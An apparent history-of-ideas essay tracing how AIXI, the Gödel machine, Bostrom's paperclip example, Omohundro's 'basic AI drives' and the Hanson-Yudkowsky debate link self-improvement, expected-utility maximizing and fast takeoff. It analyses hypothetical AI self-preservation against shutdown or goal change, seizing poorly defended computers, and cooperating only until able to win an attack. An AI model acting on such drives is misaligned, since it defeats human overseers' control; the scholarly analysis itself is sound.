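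This is an expected utility maximizer in the strict sense, with total reward as the utility. It is impossible to build, because no computer can carry out the sum over all programs. Hutter defined a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length $l$ that take at most time $t$ per cycle. It needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle, which is about $10^{30}$ times $t$ for programs of only 100 bits.

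Neither version edits its own code. In Hutter's setup the agent and the environment are separate machines that exchange symbols, so the agent's actions can't affect its own code. Hutter was trying to define optimal behavior for an agent that doesn't know what world it is in, and he didn't need an intelligence explosion to motivate the theory.

### The Gödel machine: a rewrite step by step

Jürgen Schmidhuber, in whose group at the Swiss institute IDSIA Hutter worked in these years, did want a machine that rewrites itself. He had written about programs that learn how to learn since his 1987 diploma thesis. In *Gödel Machines* (2003) he described one that may change any part of its own software, on condition that it first proves the change worthwhile. The standard is expected reward over the rest of its life:

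$$u(s, Env) = E\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's complete current state (including its code), $Env$ is the environment, $t$ is the present time, and $T$ is the end of the machine's life.

Suppose a Gödel machine earns 1 point for each puzzle it solves and will run for 1,000,000 steps. (The numbers are invented, but the procedure is Schmidhuber's.)

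1. The machine starts with a solver that needs 100 steps per puzzle, counting the time it shares with a second program, the proof searcher. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its rewards, what it knows about the environment, and its own initial code.
2. The proof searcher systematically tries out short programs that construct proofs. One of them writes a candidate for new code, which installs a solver that needs only 50 steps per puzzle and keeps the proof searcher.
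3. At step 200,000 the searcher completes a proof that $u$ is higher if the machine switches to the new code now than if it doesn't. Installing the code takes 10,000 steps, leaving 790,000 steps and 15,800 puzzles. The old solver would get through 8,000 in the 800,000 steps that remain.
4. A checking routine confirms that the theorem has the required form and sets a "switch bit" to 1.
5. The new code runs and overwrites the old. It could also have overwritten the proof searcher or the checking routine, if the proof had covered that.

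Step 3 takes more than comparing the two totals. If the machine doesn't switch, the old code keeps running and looking for other rewrites, so the proof has to show that switching now beats those later rewrites too. If the candidate threw away the proof searcher, and the old code was going to find a 40-step solver 1,000 steps later, waiting would be worth over 19,700 puzzles, and the machine could not prove that it should switch now. Because the test takes later rewrites into account, Schmidhuber calls any rewrite that passes it globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function.

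The machine can even replace its utility function, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile under the old one. That makes it stricter than Yudkowsky's 2001 goal system, which was supposed to detect when its original standard was wrong.

The machine searches for rewrites because Schmidhuber built the search in from the start, and it uses expected utility to decide which ones to accept. Anyone who wants a machine to make only good changes to itself needs a definition of "good", and expected reward is a convenient one. Schmidhuber was interested in self-improving programs long before he published this model, and the utility function gave him a test for the improvements, so his route resembles Yudkowsky's.

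The design doesn't imply an intelligence explosion either. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some useful rewrites may be impossible to prove useful, and proofs that do exist may take an extremely long time to find. A Gödel machine could therefore run without ever changing its code. The theory also doesn't show that one rewrite makes the next come sooner.

Later readers connected these ideas more closely than their inventors had. Goertzel and Pennachin published chapters by Hutter, Schmidhuber and Yudkowsky together in *Artificial General Intelligence*. LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry goes further and says that a Gödel machine "rigorously defines a specification" for an AI that becomes smarter within its original purpose. This description fits Schmidhuber's machine well, but in 2001 Yudkowsky had tried to avoid a fixed original purpose.

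### An ideal maximizer has nothing to improve

Comparing AIXI with the Gödel machine shows a problem with inferring self-improvement from maximization. Let $V^*$ be the highest expected reward that any program could get from here on, given what the agent has seen. AIXI gets $V^*$ by definition. If it could rewrite itself as another program with expected reward $V$, the gain would be $V - V^*$, which is never positive. A faster AIXI would also choose the same actions, because the theory assumes that thinking takes no time. The Gödel machine in the example gains from its rewrite only because every step counts against its reward.

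An ideal maximizer with unlimited reasoning ability might still want a telescope, more factories or a bigger budget, because these change what it can find out or do without changing how it reasons. The argument that many goals make resources useful therefore applies even to this agent, but the argument that they make greater *intelligence* useful applies only to an agent that makes mistakes or thinks too slowly.

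A limited agent can still count as an expected utility maximizer, relative to its own rough estimates. A chess program that always plays the move with the highest estimated chance of winning is maximizing in this sense, and it would win more games with better estimates. The reason to improve therefore comes from the poor estimates and a goal that better ones would serve. A goal-seeking system that fits no utility function can have both, so maximizing is the least important premise in the argument.

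This also means the two direct links work against each other. If self-improvement makes a machine more like the ideal maximizer, the machine has less reason to keep improving itself. No physical machine fully reaches that ideal, so the motive may never disappear, but it may become too weak to justify upgrades that require more and more resources.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues, including Hutter, studied this kind of agent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their framework, which is similar to AIXI's, each action also sets the agent's next program or utility function. The result depends on how the agent values its future. For example, a chess machine might value a win at 1 and a loss at 0, expect to win 60% of its games, and be able to rewrite its utility function so that every outcome is worth 1.

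- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. It expects a score of 1 after the rewrite and 0.6 without it, so it rewrites.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but doesn't foresee that a rewrite will change how it plays. It expects 0.6 either way and may rewrite by accident.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and foresees the change. It sees that it would stop trying to win, so it declines.

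The result for realistic agents supports the point about ideal maximizers. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out optimal, it may rewrite itself, but only into versions that choose equally well by its original utility function, so it gains nothing by doing so. The point still needs careful wording, because a perfectly rational hedonistic agent can have a strong reason to modify itself due to how its values are set up, even though the change doesn't make it more capable.

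The proof also assumes that the environment doesn't react to the rewriting itself. Yudkowsky had noticed an exception of that sort in 2001. An AI that wants growth may have good reason to change its goals if it learns that someone will destroy it unless it does.

These theorems cover agents that are already optimal, but only limited agents have a reason to make themselves smarter. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2021) studied several kinds of limitation in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They found that if an agent sometimes fails to choose the best action, its errors can compound through successive rewrites and its performance can deteriorate exponentially. This undermines the assumption that self-modification leads to rationality. A machine with a reason to improve itself may also be bad at judging which changes are improvements, which is presumably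 why Schmidhuber insisted on proofs.

### Bostrom's paperclips

Bostrom discussed both speed and goals in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He thought reaching human-level AI would be much harder than going from there to superintelligence, so the last step might take days rather than years. He expected a superintelligence to produce still more advanced ones by creating better hardware and improving its own source code. These are claims about ability, as in Good's paper, and Bostrom didn't mention a goal that would lead the machine to do these things.

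He argued that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. Its only aim could be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that aim. If programmers made a serious mistake in designing the goal system, the machine might turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky had described a similar catastrophe in 2001, in which an AI converts the solar system into computing hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. He thought it would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" to give an AI that problem as its only top-level goal.

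Bostrom's paperclip machine is a maximizer, though he doesn't call it one, because its goal is to make "as many as possible." He doesn't use the example to argue for fast self-improvement. The machine is already superintelligent, and he never says that it would make itself smarter in order to make more paperclips.

Power connects the two topics in Bostrom's paper. He thought the first superintelligence might have no rivals, because it would plan better than anyone else and could develop new technologies. He thought it could then block any interference with its top goal, which is why he put so much weight on the goal its creators give it. A sudden arrival makes a lack of rivals more plausible, though he doesn't say so explicitly. His reasons for expecting a sudden arrival don't depend on the paperclip example. If the arrival took decades instead, a paperclip machine with no rivals would be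 just as dangerous, but someone would have to explain how it came to have none.

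## 2007 and 2008: Omohundro's argument in both directions

Steve Omohundro was trying to build self-improving software when he began giving talks about how it would behave. He ran a company called Self-Aware Systems and sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board, and in September 2007 he spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit in San Francisco. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he said that one might expect a self-improving AI to be extremely unpredictable, because someone who understands today's version may not understand the version it turns itself into.

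Yudkowsky had said much the same in 1996. Omohundro still thought economics offered a way to predict such minds. He argued that self-improvement will remove a machine's irrational preferences, whether it starts as a neural network, a theorem prover or an evolutionary algorithm, and that only expected utility maximizers have none left. If every machine ends up as an expected utility maximizer, we can predict roughly how its later versions will behave without following each rewrite. In the abstract of the accompanying paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) writes that self-improvement makes systems "converge to an architecture" from von Neumann's work on economics.

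Omohundro derived the maximizer framing from self-improvement, which neither Good nor Yudkowsky had done. Within six months he had also argued in the opposite direction, from maximizing to self-improvement, so his papers and talks are the best place to check whether the two ideas support each other or the reasoning is circular.

### Expected utility as a programming tool

Omohundro's October 2007 *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* gives some idea of why a programmer would turn to decision theory. He began with software failures, including an overflow error that blew up a $500 million rocket. He recalled that fifteen researchers and graduate students had examined a snippet of about 30 lines over six months before anyone noticed a serious bug. He estimated that an average programmer produces about nine lines of working code a day. He concluded that programs, rather than people, should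 write and improve software.

A program that writes code has to make choices without knowing all the relevant facts. For example, the best way to store data depends on what data will arrive later. Omohundro treated these choices as economic decisions and used expected utility to make them.

His main example is dividing a fixed amount of memory between two programs so that their total running time is as short as possible. Suppose (with invented numbers) that there are 50 units of memory, and that the programs take $900/s_1$ and $400/s_2$ seconds when given $s_1$ and $s_2$ units. An equal split takes 36 + 16 = 52 seconds. Another unit would then save the first program about 1.4 seconds and the second only about 0.6, so the first should get more. With 30 units for the first and 20 for the second, the total is 30 + 20 = 50 seconds, and moving more memory between them no longer helps because another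 unit would save about one second in either program.

Omohundro called this the Resource Balance Principle and applied it to compilers, memories, company budgets and the relative sizes of the heart and lungs. In this part of the talk, a self-improving program uses expected utility to determine which changes count as improvements, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. It is unsurprising that someone building such programs would think about maximizers, though the talk is better evidence of how Omohundro explained the idea than of how he arrived at it.

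### The loop in the Summit talk

In the Summit talk, Omohundro takes a self-improving machine as given, argues that it will become a maximizer, and then lists four drives that a maximizer will have:

- *efficiency*: getting more out of the same resources, for example through better algorithms
- *self-preservation*: avoiding outcomes in which someone shuts it off or alters its goals
- *acquisition*: obtaining more matter, energy, space and time
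- *creativity*: finding new subgoals that raise its expected utility

He called these "drives" because a system will follow them unless its goals give it a reason not to, and because ignoring them has a downside. The efficiency drive is mostly a drive to self-improve. Omohundro said that one of the first things the system would do is rebalance its own parts, and that it would then improve its algorithms and data compression. So in the talk he reasons from self-improvement to maximizing, and then back to self-improvement.

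That's fine as a description of what companies like his were trying to build, since the engineers put the self-improvement in at the start. But Omohundro also said that the discussion applies to *all* AIs, because any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself. This doesn't follow, because his reason covers only systems that are already rational, and those don't need to converge to rationality. It doesn't cover an AI with muddled preferences and no interest in changing itself.

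### The chain that starts from goals

He fixed this in the Stanford talk, about six weeks later. He said there that "*any* AI" would want to improve itself, because an AI has goals and improving itself makes all its later actions more effective. "The next step", he said, is that self-improving AIs will want to be rational.

*The Basic AI Drives*, which Omohundro posted in November 2007 and published in February 2008, follows the same order. Its abstract starts from "goal-seeking systems" instead of self-improving ones. The 2007 and 2008 papers list different drives, as the LessWrong Wiki notes. Since the papers appeared only two months apart, it seems more likely that Omohundro was fixing the start of his argument than that he had changed his mind.

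The shortest version comes from a talk in March 2008, which Omohundro published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). It has four steps:

1. A change that makes a system more efficient, or a faster learner, improves everything it does afterwards. A system with a goal will therefore want to make such changes.
2. Later versions will change themselves too. To keep those changes in the service of its present goals, the system has to work out what its goals are and state them clearly.
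3. As it examines itself, the system finds preferences that could make it lose resources for nothing, and removes them.
4. A system with no such preferences left acts like an expected utility maximizer.

The first step is the self-improvement drive. Suppose a chess robot expects to play 10,000 more games and win half of them. If it gives up 100 games to work on its own program and then wins 55% of the rest, it wins 5,445 games instead of 5,000. To choose this, the robot only has to prefer winning more games and foresee the effect of the change, even if its other preferences are inconsistent.

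Omohundro thought it was hopeless to try to stop a robot from improving itself. A robot that can't edit its own code could build a second machine to run the improved version, and he thought it would also find a way around a programmed revulsion to editing itself. Whether it would depends on what the revulsion covers. A robot that dislikes only editing its own code still has reason to use an improved proxy, but one that also dislikes having improved proxies does not. Omohundro's own definition allows for the second robot, because it describes a drive as a tendency that is present "unless explicitly counteracted".

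The second step explains why a system would want explicit goals, but explicit goals need not form a utility function. Omohundro imagines that the robot must also play checkers and has to decide how to weigh the two games. It could adopt the rule that chess always comes first and checkers only breaks ties. That rule is clear, but no single scale of utilities represents it, because no number of checkers wins makes up for even a tiny loss in the chance of winning at chess. The rule violates continuity, the one axiom for which Gustafsson has no full money pump.

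### Driving in circles

Omohundro illustrates the third step with someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Memphis, this person drives to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis, and is ready to repeat the trip with less fuel. Unlike Gustafsson's academic, the driver can lose resources without anyone offering a clever series of trades.

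In the Summit talk, Omohundro described a real bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival. It flew into the bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month to do it again. Evolution would remove this behavior if the species lived among shiny bumpers for long enough, but it only corrects mistakes that actually harm animals. Markets likewise correct only the mistakes that somebody is exploiting. He thought a self-improving AI would go further, because it could look for every situation in which it *might* lose resources and fix the problem in advance.

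This step of the argument depends on self-modification. People also have circular or inconsistent preferences, but they can't simply rewrite them. Omohundro used this difference to explain why economic theory might describe AIs better than it describes humans.

A driver who notices the circle may still not know how to break it. Reversing any one of the three preferences would work, and each reversal puts a different city on top. The driver could also keep all three preferences and adopt a rule against making more than one trip. Any of these changes saves fuel, so a driver who needs the fuel for something else has a reason to choose one. But a driver who cares a great deal about all three comparisons may prefer to pay for the fuel.

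The fourth step extends the argument to uncertain outcomes. Suppose an agent thinks each horse in a two-horse race has a 60% chance of winning. It will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first horse wins, and the same for a ticket on the second. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets at that price collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whichever horse wins. Omohundro calls such offers "Dutch bets". He preferred this kind of argument to a list of axioms because an AI that developed in some complicated way need not follow anyone's axioms, but is still worse off if it breaks them.

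### A circle or a chain

The 2008 argument introduces maximizing only at the end, and its first step doesn't assume that the system is a maximizer. The maximizer may then have further reasons to improve itself, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

The strength of Omohundro's starting assumption depends on which definition of AI we use. At Stanford, he described a system that has some goals and acts to make them more likely, which covers people as well as machines. In March 2008 he described one that takes the actions *most* likely to accomplish its goal. Under the second definition, a system with a single goal that it either reaches or doesn't is already an expected utility maximizer, because if success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, the expected utility of an act equals its chance of success. The argument would then be circular. With several competing goals, even the stronger definition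 doesn't specify how to trade one off against another, so the later steps of the argument are still needed.

Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later restatement, again obscures the order of the argument. It says systems redesign themselves "in the service of their expected utility", so it assumes a maximizer from the start. The same passage describes any irrationality as an opportunity for self-improvement and calls rational systems "a kind of attracting surface". A reader of only this version could reasonably think that Omohundro derived the self-improvement drive from maximizing, but in 2008 he derived it from having goals.

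### Nothing about speed

None of the four steps says how much a system gains from improving itself. Suppose its ability starts at 1, the first round of improvement adds 1, and each later round adds $r$ times as much as the one before. After $n$ rounds, for any $r$ other than 1, its ability is

$$A_n = 1 + \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

| Rounds | Ability if $r = 0.5$ | Ability if $r = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
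| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.998 | 16.9 |
| 50 | just under 3 | about 1,165 |

With $r = 0.5$, ability never reaches 3, and with $r = 1.1$, it grows without limit. The motive for another round is the same in both cases, because each round makes the system somewhat better at reaching its goal. If each round takes a lot of resources, the system with $r = 0.5$ will eventually stop because the gains have shrunk, even though its goals haven't changed.

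Even $r = 1.1$ doesn't imply a fast takeoff, because the formula measures time in rounds, not days. Fifty rounds take about two days if each takes an hour, but half a century if each takes a year. The formula also doesn't specify whether the improvement happens in one machine or across an industry.

Some of Omohundro's own examples include limits on improvement. In the memory example, the total falls from 52 seconds to 50 and can't fall further without more memory. He also cited a theorem of Hutter's about a program that, on large enough instances of any well-defined problem, takes at most about five times as long as the fastest possible program. A machine that already had Hutter's program could speed up such work at most about fivefold by finding better software. Omohundro said the result wasn't directly practical, so real machines would have much more room for improvement, but the theorem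 doesn't support the idea that software gains must continue forever.

Omohundro quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion in both 2007 talks. He used it to show what was at stake, saying that if there was any chance Good was right, people needed to study the technology carefully. He mentioned Ray Kurzweil's timeline of ten to forty years but said he didn't know if it was true. The closest he came to a claim about speed was saying that AI and molecular manufacturing would each lead to the other "quite quickly". That claim is about what the technologies make possible, and it would be just as true of an AI that only did what its engineers asked.

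So Omohundro derived the maximizer framing from self-improvement, but not from an intelligence explosion. A machine could remove its circular preferences in one slow edit and never become much more intelligent. Someone who rejects all four of his steps could also still accept Good's argument, which is about what machines can design.

### Systems that trade and own property

Omohundro also did not assume that there would be only one such system. He expected self-preserving AIs to want a "social infrastructure" that protects property rights. He called the balance between attack and defense among these systems a critical question that people were only beginning to understand.

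One of his suggestions was "energy encryption", in which a weak system stores its energy in a scrambled form that only it can unscramble, and destroys the key if a stronger system takes it over. To use invented numbers again, suppose the weak system holds 100 units of energy and conquering it uses 10. The stronger system gains 90 by attacking if the energy is unencrypted but loses 10 if it is encrypted, so in the second case even a trade worth 5 is better. The stronger system maximizes the same utility function in both cases, and it trades in the second because the weak system can deny it the energy.

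In March 2008 Omohundro described another strategic case, which he credited to Carl Shulman, a commenter on the paper. An AI normally wants to keep its utility function unchanged, but it might add a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, and show the change to a rival so that the rival has a reason not to attack. This exception makes sense only if there are other agents to deter.

Omohundro continued with this theme in his later talks, where he looked for a theoretical basis for "stable peaceful societies and ecosystems" (abstracts in Self-Aware Systems, 2009). The talks are good evidence that the maximizer framing doesn't force a writer to focus on a single system. Omohundro used the framing as much as anyone, and it led him to think about markets and constitutions.

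Omohundro's practical advice was more traditional. In the Summit talk, he called the choice of utility function the critical issue and compared it to making a wish in a genie story. The 2007 paper's abstract lists two ways to influence the outcome: the design of the first systems and the social context in which they operate. In his account, both matter because a badly chosen goal does less damage if others can defend themselves.

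### Shulman on AIs that might lose

Shulman (2010) developed the strategic side into an objection. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* argues that the drives are less threatening in AIs that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to win, and has less reason to fight because cooperation may offer it more.

To put this in symbols, let $p$ be the AI's chance of winning, and let $S$, $F$ and $C$ be its utilities for successful aggression, failed aggression and cooperation. It does better by attacking only if

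$$pS + (1-p)F > C$$

With $S = 100$, $F = 0$ and $C = 60$, an attack makes sense for the AI only if its chance of winning is above 60%. An AI with a 30% chance gets an expected 30 from attacking and 60 from cooperating. If people can credibly promise it a deal worth 90, that threshold rises to 90%. Shulman suggests making such commitments, and also building AIs whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, so they would gain very little by winning a war.

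Shulman challenges the step from wanting resources to taking them from people, which depends on how powerful the AI is. He doesn't challenge the claim that AIs will become maximizers, and his argument requires the AI to compare expected utilities sensibly.

The self-improvement drive suggests a reply to Shulman's objection. An AI with a 30% chance of winning today might cooperate while it improves itself, then attack once its chance is 95%. Whether that plan works depends largely on how fast the AI improves. If the improvement takes decades, people have time to notice, strengthen their defenses and offer better terms. If it takes days, cooperation may be the AI's best option for too short a time to matter. Shulman's objection is therefore strongest if improvement is slow, which Omohundro's argument doesn't rule out.

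### A case study of the prediction

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) made a broader criticism in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, which takes Omohundro's paper as one of five cases. They had earlier published this analysis as a blog post, *AI prediction case study 5*. They distinguish the claim that an AI of generic design *could* develop the drives from the claim that it very likely *would*. They think Omohundro provides strong evidence for the first claim, since each change in his story makes the AI better at its goal, but that the second needs further assumptions.

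Armstrong and his coauthors start with humans. If the drives appear in almost any intelligent system, they should appear in us, but many people make no effort to become more rational, and some turn down careers that would bring them power. The Puritan minister John Cotton warned that learning made people fitter to serve Satan. In his March 2008 talk, Omohundro offered the $8 billion human self-improvement industry as evidence that self-improvement is a kind of force of nature. Armstrong and his coauthors reply that if people who want to improve themselves are evidence for the thesis, those who don't should be evidence against it.

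A commenter on the post objected that someone who gives up some mental ability for pleasure is just trading a means for an end, as people do when they spend money on trips to Tahiti. The commenter added that humans have short lives and that learning takes them a lot of effort, which wouldn't apply to most AIs. Both points have some force, but the strong claim still needs evidence about how easy self-improvement will be for a machine.

 

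Omohundro expects only systems that can rewrite themselves to converge on rationality, so on his account inconsistent humans are not a counterexample. They do bear on his claim that anything with goals has a drive to improve itself. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, returned to "the messy case of human motivations" as one of four possible weaknesses in the theory, by then also associated with Bostrom, who had restated it.

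The case study's most important objections concern the third step. An agent may lose something by becoming a maximizer, because it would then sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An AI that doesn't fully understand its own values might leave one out by mistake and never get it back, so it could reasonably decide that some inconsistency is safer. Omohundro himself stressed that self-modification is dangerous because a subtle change in a system's goals could spoil its entire future. He expected this danger to make AIs study themselves carefully before editing anything, but it could also make them leave their preferences unchanged.

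The losses from inconsistency may also be small. People fall for extended warranties, but they don't usually lose money to the same trick again and again. If an AI loses $1,000 a year to its inconsistencies and a full repair costs $1 million, the repair takes a thousand years to pay for itself. Omohundro allowed for this when he said that an AI would remove its irrationalities if doing so wasn't too expensive, and the 2013 restatement refers to the best behavior for a system's "level of resources". With that qualification, the prediction is that AIs will remove inconsistencies only when doing so saves more resources than it uses. How close that would bring them to being maximizers is an empirical question.

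Armstrong and his coauthors think the pressure to become consistent is greatest in a highly competitive environment, where others will exploit a weakness. They add that groups of agents might instead agree to give up some individual rationality for cohesion. The point about competition is a problem for anyone who combines the maximizer framing with a single dominant AI, because an AI with no rivals has nobody to take its money and so lacks one of the main reasons to become consistent. It can still waste resources by driving in circles, and it may still look for flaws in advance, as Omohundro expected.

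Their last objection is that *any* sequence of decisions maximizes some utility function, if we allow the function to be strange enough. The driver who circles between three cities perfectly maximizes time spent circling between them. Omohundro avoids this problem by counting only what the agent's own values count as a loss, but then we need to know those values before we can call the behavior irrational. Predicting that maximizers will be dangerous also requires assuming that their utility functions will be fairly simple and leave out most of what people care about. The case study finds this assumption plausible but unproven.

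Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Omohundro's predictions work much better as a warning about what could happen than as a claim about what must happen. They also think the theory is useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics. A designer who thinks a particular AI will be safer than the model predicts can then explain which of the model's assumptions the AI violates.

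## 2008 to 2014: from a self-improving agent to a single dominant one

Yudkowsky presented his views to a wider academic audience in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on catastrophic risks. He probably didn't get its main ideas from Omohundro, because the draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) is dated 31 August 2006, a year before Omohundro's Summit talk.

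In the chapter, he separated what an AI could do from what it would want. A superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, but that alone is no reason to expect a future full of them, because the machine would also need a motive to build them. Likewise, an AI that can rewrite itself won't necessarily do so.

He compared takeoff to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. If the average is 0.9994, a thousand neutrons dwindle to two or three after 10,000 generations, while an average of 1.0006 turns them into about 400,000. If improvements to an AI lead to further improvements in this way, a small change could take it from almost no progress to very rapid progress, whatever its goals.

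He then connected takeoff to a single dominant AI through what he called a first-mover effect, in which the first AI to cross some threshold determines what happens to everyone else. The threshold could be self-sustaining improvement, but he also gave other examples, such as nanotechnology. An AI that got nanotechnology six hours before a rival might be able to shut down the rival's research, even if the two were almost equally intelligent. So in 2008 he already had an argument for a single dominant AI that didn't require it to be far smarter than the rest.

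### Optimization as a common source

Yudkowsky used the idea of optimization to think about both goals and takeoff. He explained it in a June 2008 blog post, which appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He says a mind's power is its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. If you shuffle the atoms of a car at random, you will almost never get anything that travels, so a designer who wants to travel and produces a car has hit a very small target.

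The size of the target depends on how the designer ranks the possible outcomes. In another post that year, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggested finding the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process achieved, and converting that fraction to bits:

$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2(\text{fraction at least as good})$$

If only one outcome in 1,024 is as good as the actual one, the process exerted 10 bits of optimization.

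This is similar to the maximizer framing but weaker, because the formula uses only the order of the outcomes. Expected utility maximization also depends on how much better one outcome is than another, which is why two utility functions with the same order could lead the walker with the umbrella to opposite choices. Yudkowsky knew that his notion was looser. He says that neither evolution nor humans have consistent utility functions, so calling them optimization processes is an approximation.

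To get from optimization to takeoff, he asks what is doing the optimizing. Natural selection produced cats, but cats don't redesign natural selection. Scientists make discoveries with brains that their discoveries leave unchanged. An AI that could redesign itself would be both the optimizer and the product. He expresses the difference by replacing the first of these equations with the second:

$$y = f(t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = f(y)$$

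Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI to someone who reinvests the $10 a bond pays each year and so earns compound interest, rather than spending it and getting only another $10 the next year. He didn't think the equation for compound interest could describe a real AI, but he thought the feedback was a good reason not to extrapolate from past trends.

He also pointed out that feedback alone doesn't produce an explosion. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can process its own code. It might become 50% faster and then find nothing else to change. He expected a self-improving AI either to stall like the compiler or to explode, because he thought anything in between would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

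So optimization is a common source of both beliefs, at least for Yudkowsky, but neither follows from it alone. It suggests that a more powerful AI will be better at hitting its target, whatever the target is, but concluding that the AI will be an expected utility maximizer takes something like Omohundro's coherence argument. It also suggests that an optimizer could work on improving itself, but an explosion requires strong returns on that work. Someone could accept one of these extra premises and reject the other.

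Yudkowsky mostly had the programmers supply the motive for self-improvement. He described recursion as what happens when you give an AI the problem of redesigning its own algorithms. In one of his examples, though, an AI works out that its planned changes will take fifty years, so it speeds them up by taking over poorly defended computers across the Internet, or perhaps by renting them legally. Nobody asked it to do that, so it must want to improve, or want something that improving would help with. In his account, a self-improvement drive can speed up the takeoff, but the takeoff doesn't depend on it.

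Yudkowsky also thought that self-improvement would eventually make an AI's goals permanent. In his default scenario, researchers with a shallow understanding build an AI that changes itself haphazardly, and its values may drift. Once it is smart enough to guarantee the effects of its changes, its values freeze forever. Omohundro had also argued that self-improving systems would protect their goals. But a goal can be protected or frozen without fitting a utility function, and Yudkowsky doesn't argue here that it would fit one.

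### What Hanson disputed

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated takeoff with Yudkowsky on the blog they shared, *Overcoming Bias*, mostly in November and December 2008. The Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later wrote on its page for *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* that the dispute was in particular about whether AIs could improve their own abilities very quickly, or "foom". This description leaves out what Hanson came to see as the main disagreement.

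Hanson opened with an imaginary company that secretly improves its tools for improving tools until it can take over the world. He thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding a few years later and never became radically more productive than anyone else. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs would do better.

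At first, Robin Hanson was bothered most by the speed of the takeoff, which he understood Yudkowsky to predict would involve about sixty doublings of ability within roughly a week. Yudkowsky answered that this was too extreme, except perhaps at the very end. He expected people to spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point, after which its ability would grow between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it had nanotechnology. He also said that a two-year takeoff would still support his argument.

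By 7 December Hanson thought "the real sticking point" was locality, or whether one project could get far ahead of the rest. He distinguished a system's architecture (its basic design) from its content (the particular things it knows and can do). If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and developers share much of that content, the whole industry could grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. To win, one project would need a series of deep insights into architecture that others lacked. Even twenty insights, each doubling the system's effectiveness, would make it only about a million times more effective, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world.

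Hanson also expected rapid change. He thought historical trends pointed to a transition some time in the next century, lasting several years, to economic growth a hundred or a thousand times faster than today's. Growth had jumped like this with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and he noted that the gains had spread more equally each time. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed much more about who would be part of the takeoff than about how fast it would be. According to Kaj Sotala's summary, printed with the debate, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance to a single hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

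Hanson and Yudkowsky barely disagreed about the maximizer picture. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson wrote that economists already assume agents with stable, selfish desires who make no mental mistakes. To a first approximation, he said, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs. Yudkowsky agreed that AIs would be more like economic agents than people are. Hanson questioned whether one measure of "smarts" could summarize an AI's abilities, and he asked why an AI would be truly selfish just because nobody had designed it to be friendly. But he routinely used idealized rational agents, and they led him to think about markets, insurance and property rights.

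Yudkowsky introduced the maximizer later in the argument, to predict what an AI would do once it was ahead. He imagined an unfriendly AI with a decisive lead that could get 10 units of utility by sharing its technology and trading, or 1,000 by taking over the universe. He expected it to take over "as a matter of simple decision theory". Hanson accepted this for an AI that saw itself in a total war, but he wanted to know how the AI would come to have that choice.

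Yudkowsky and Hanson debated live in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did. Before the debate, 45 audience members agreed with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 agreed with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, and many more people were undecided.

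### How much depended on takeoff

In the debate, Yudkowsky said what he would do if he was wrong and minds couldn't improve themselves quickly enough to take over, which is unusually direct evidence of why he concentrated on a single AI. He would want human minds running on computers to set up a constitutional system, possibly controlled by majority vote. In a comment, he added that he would put more effort into human intelligence enhancement and into AI that doesn't take off. His plan to build one carefully designed AI therefore depended heavily on a fast local takeoff, and apparently not on whether AIs are maximizers.

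Hanson accepted the same conditional. He summarized Yudkowsky's position this way: if a small AI could suddenly take over the world, and nobody could stop everyone else from building one, the only reasonable strategy was to be first with a friendly AI. He wrote that he didn't disagree with that part, but he rejected the urgency because he rejected the takeoff it depended on.

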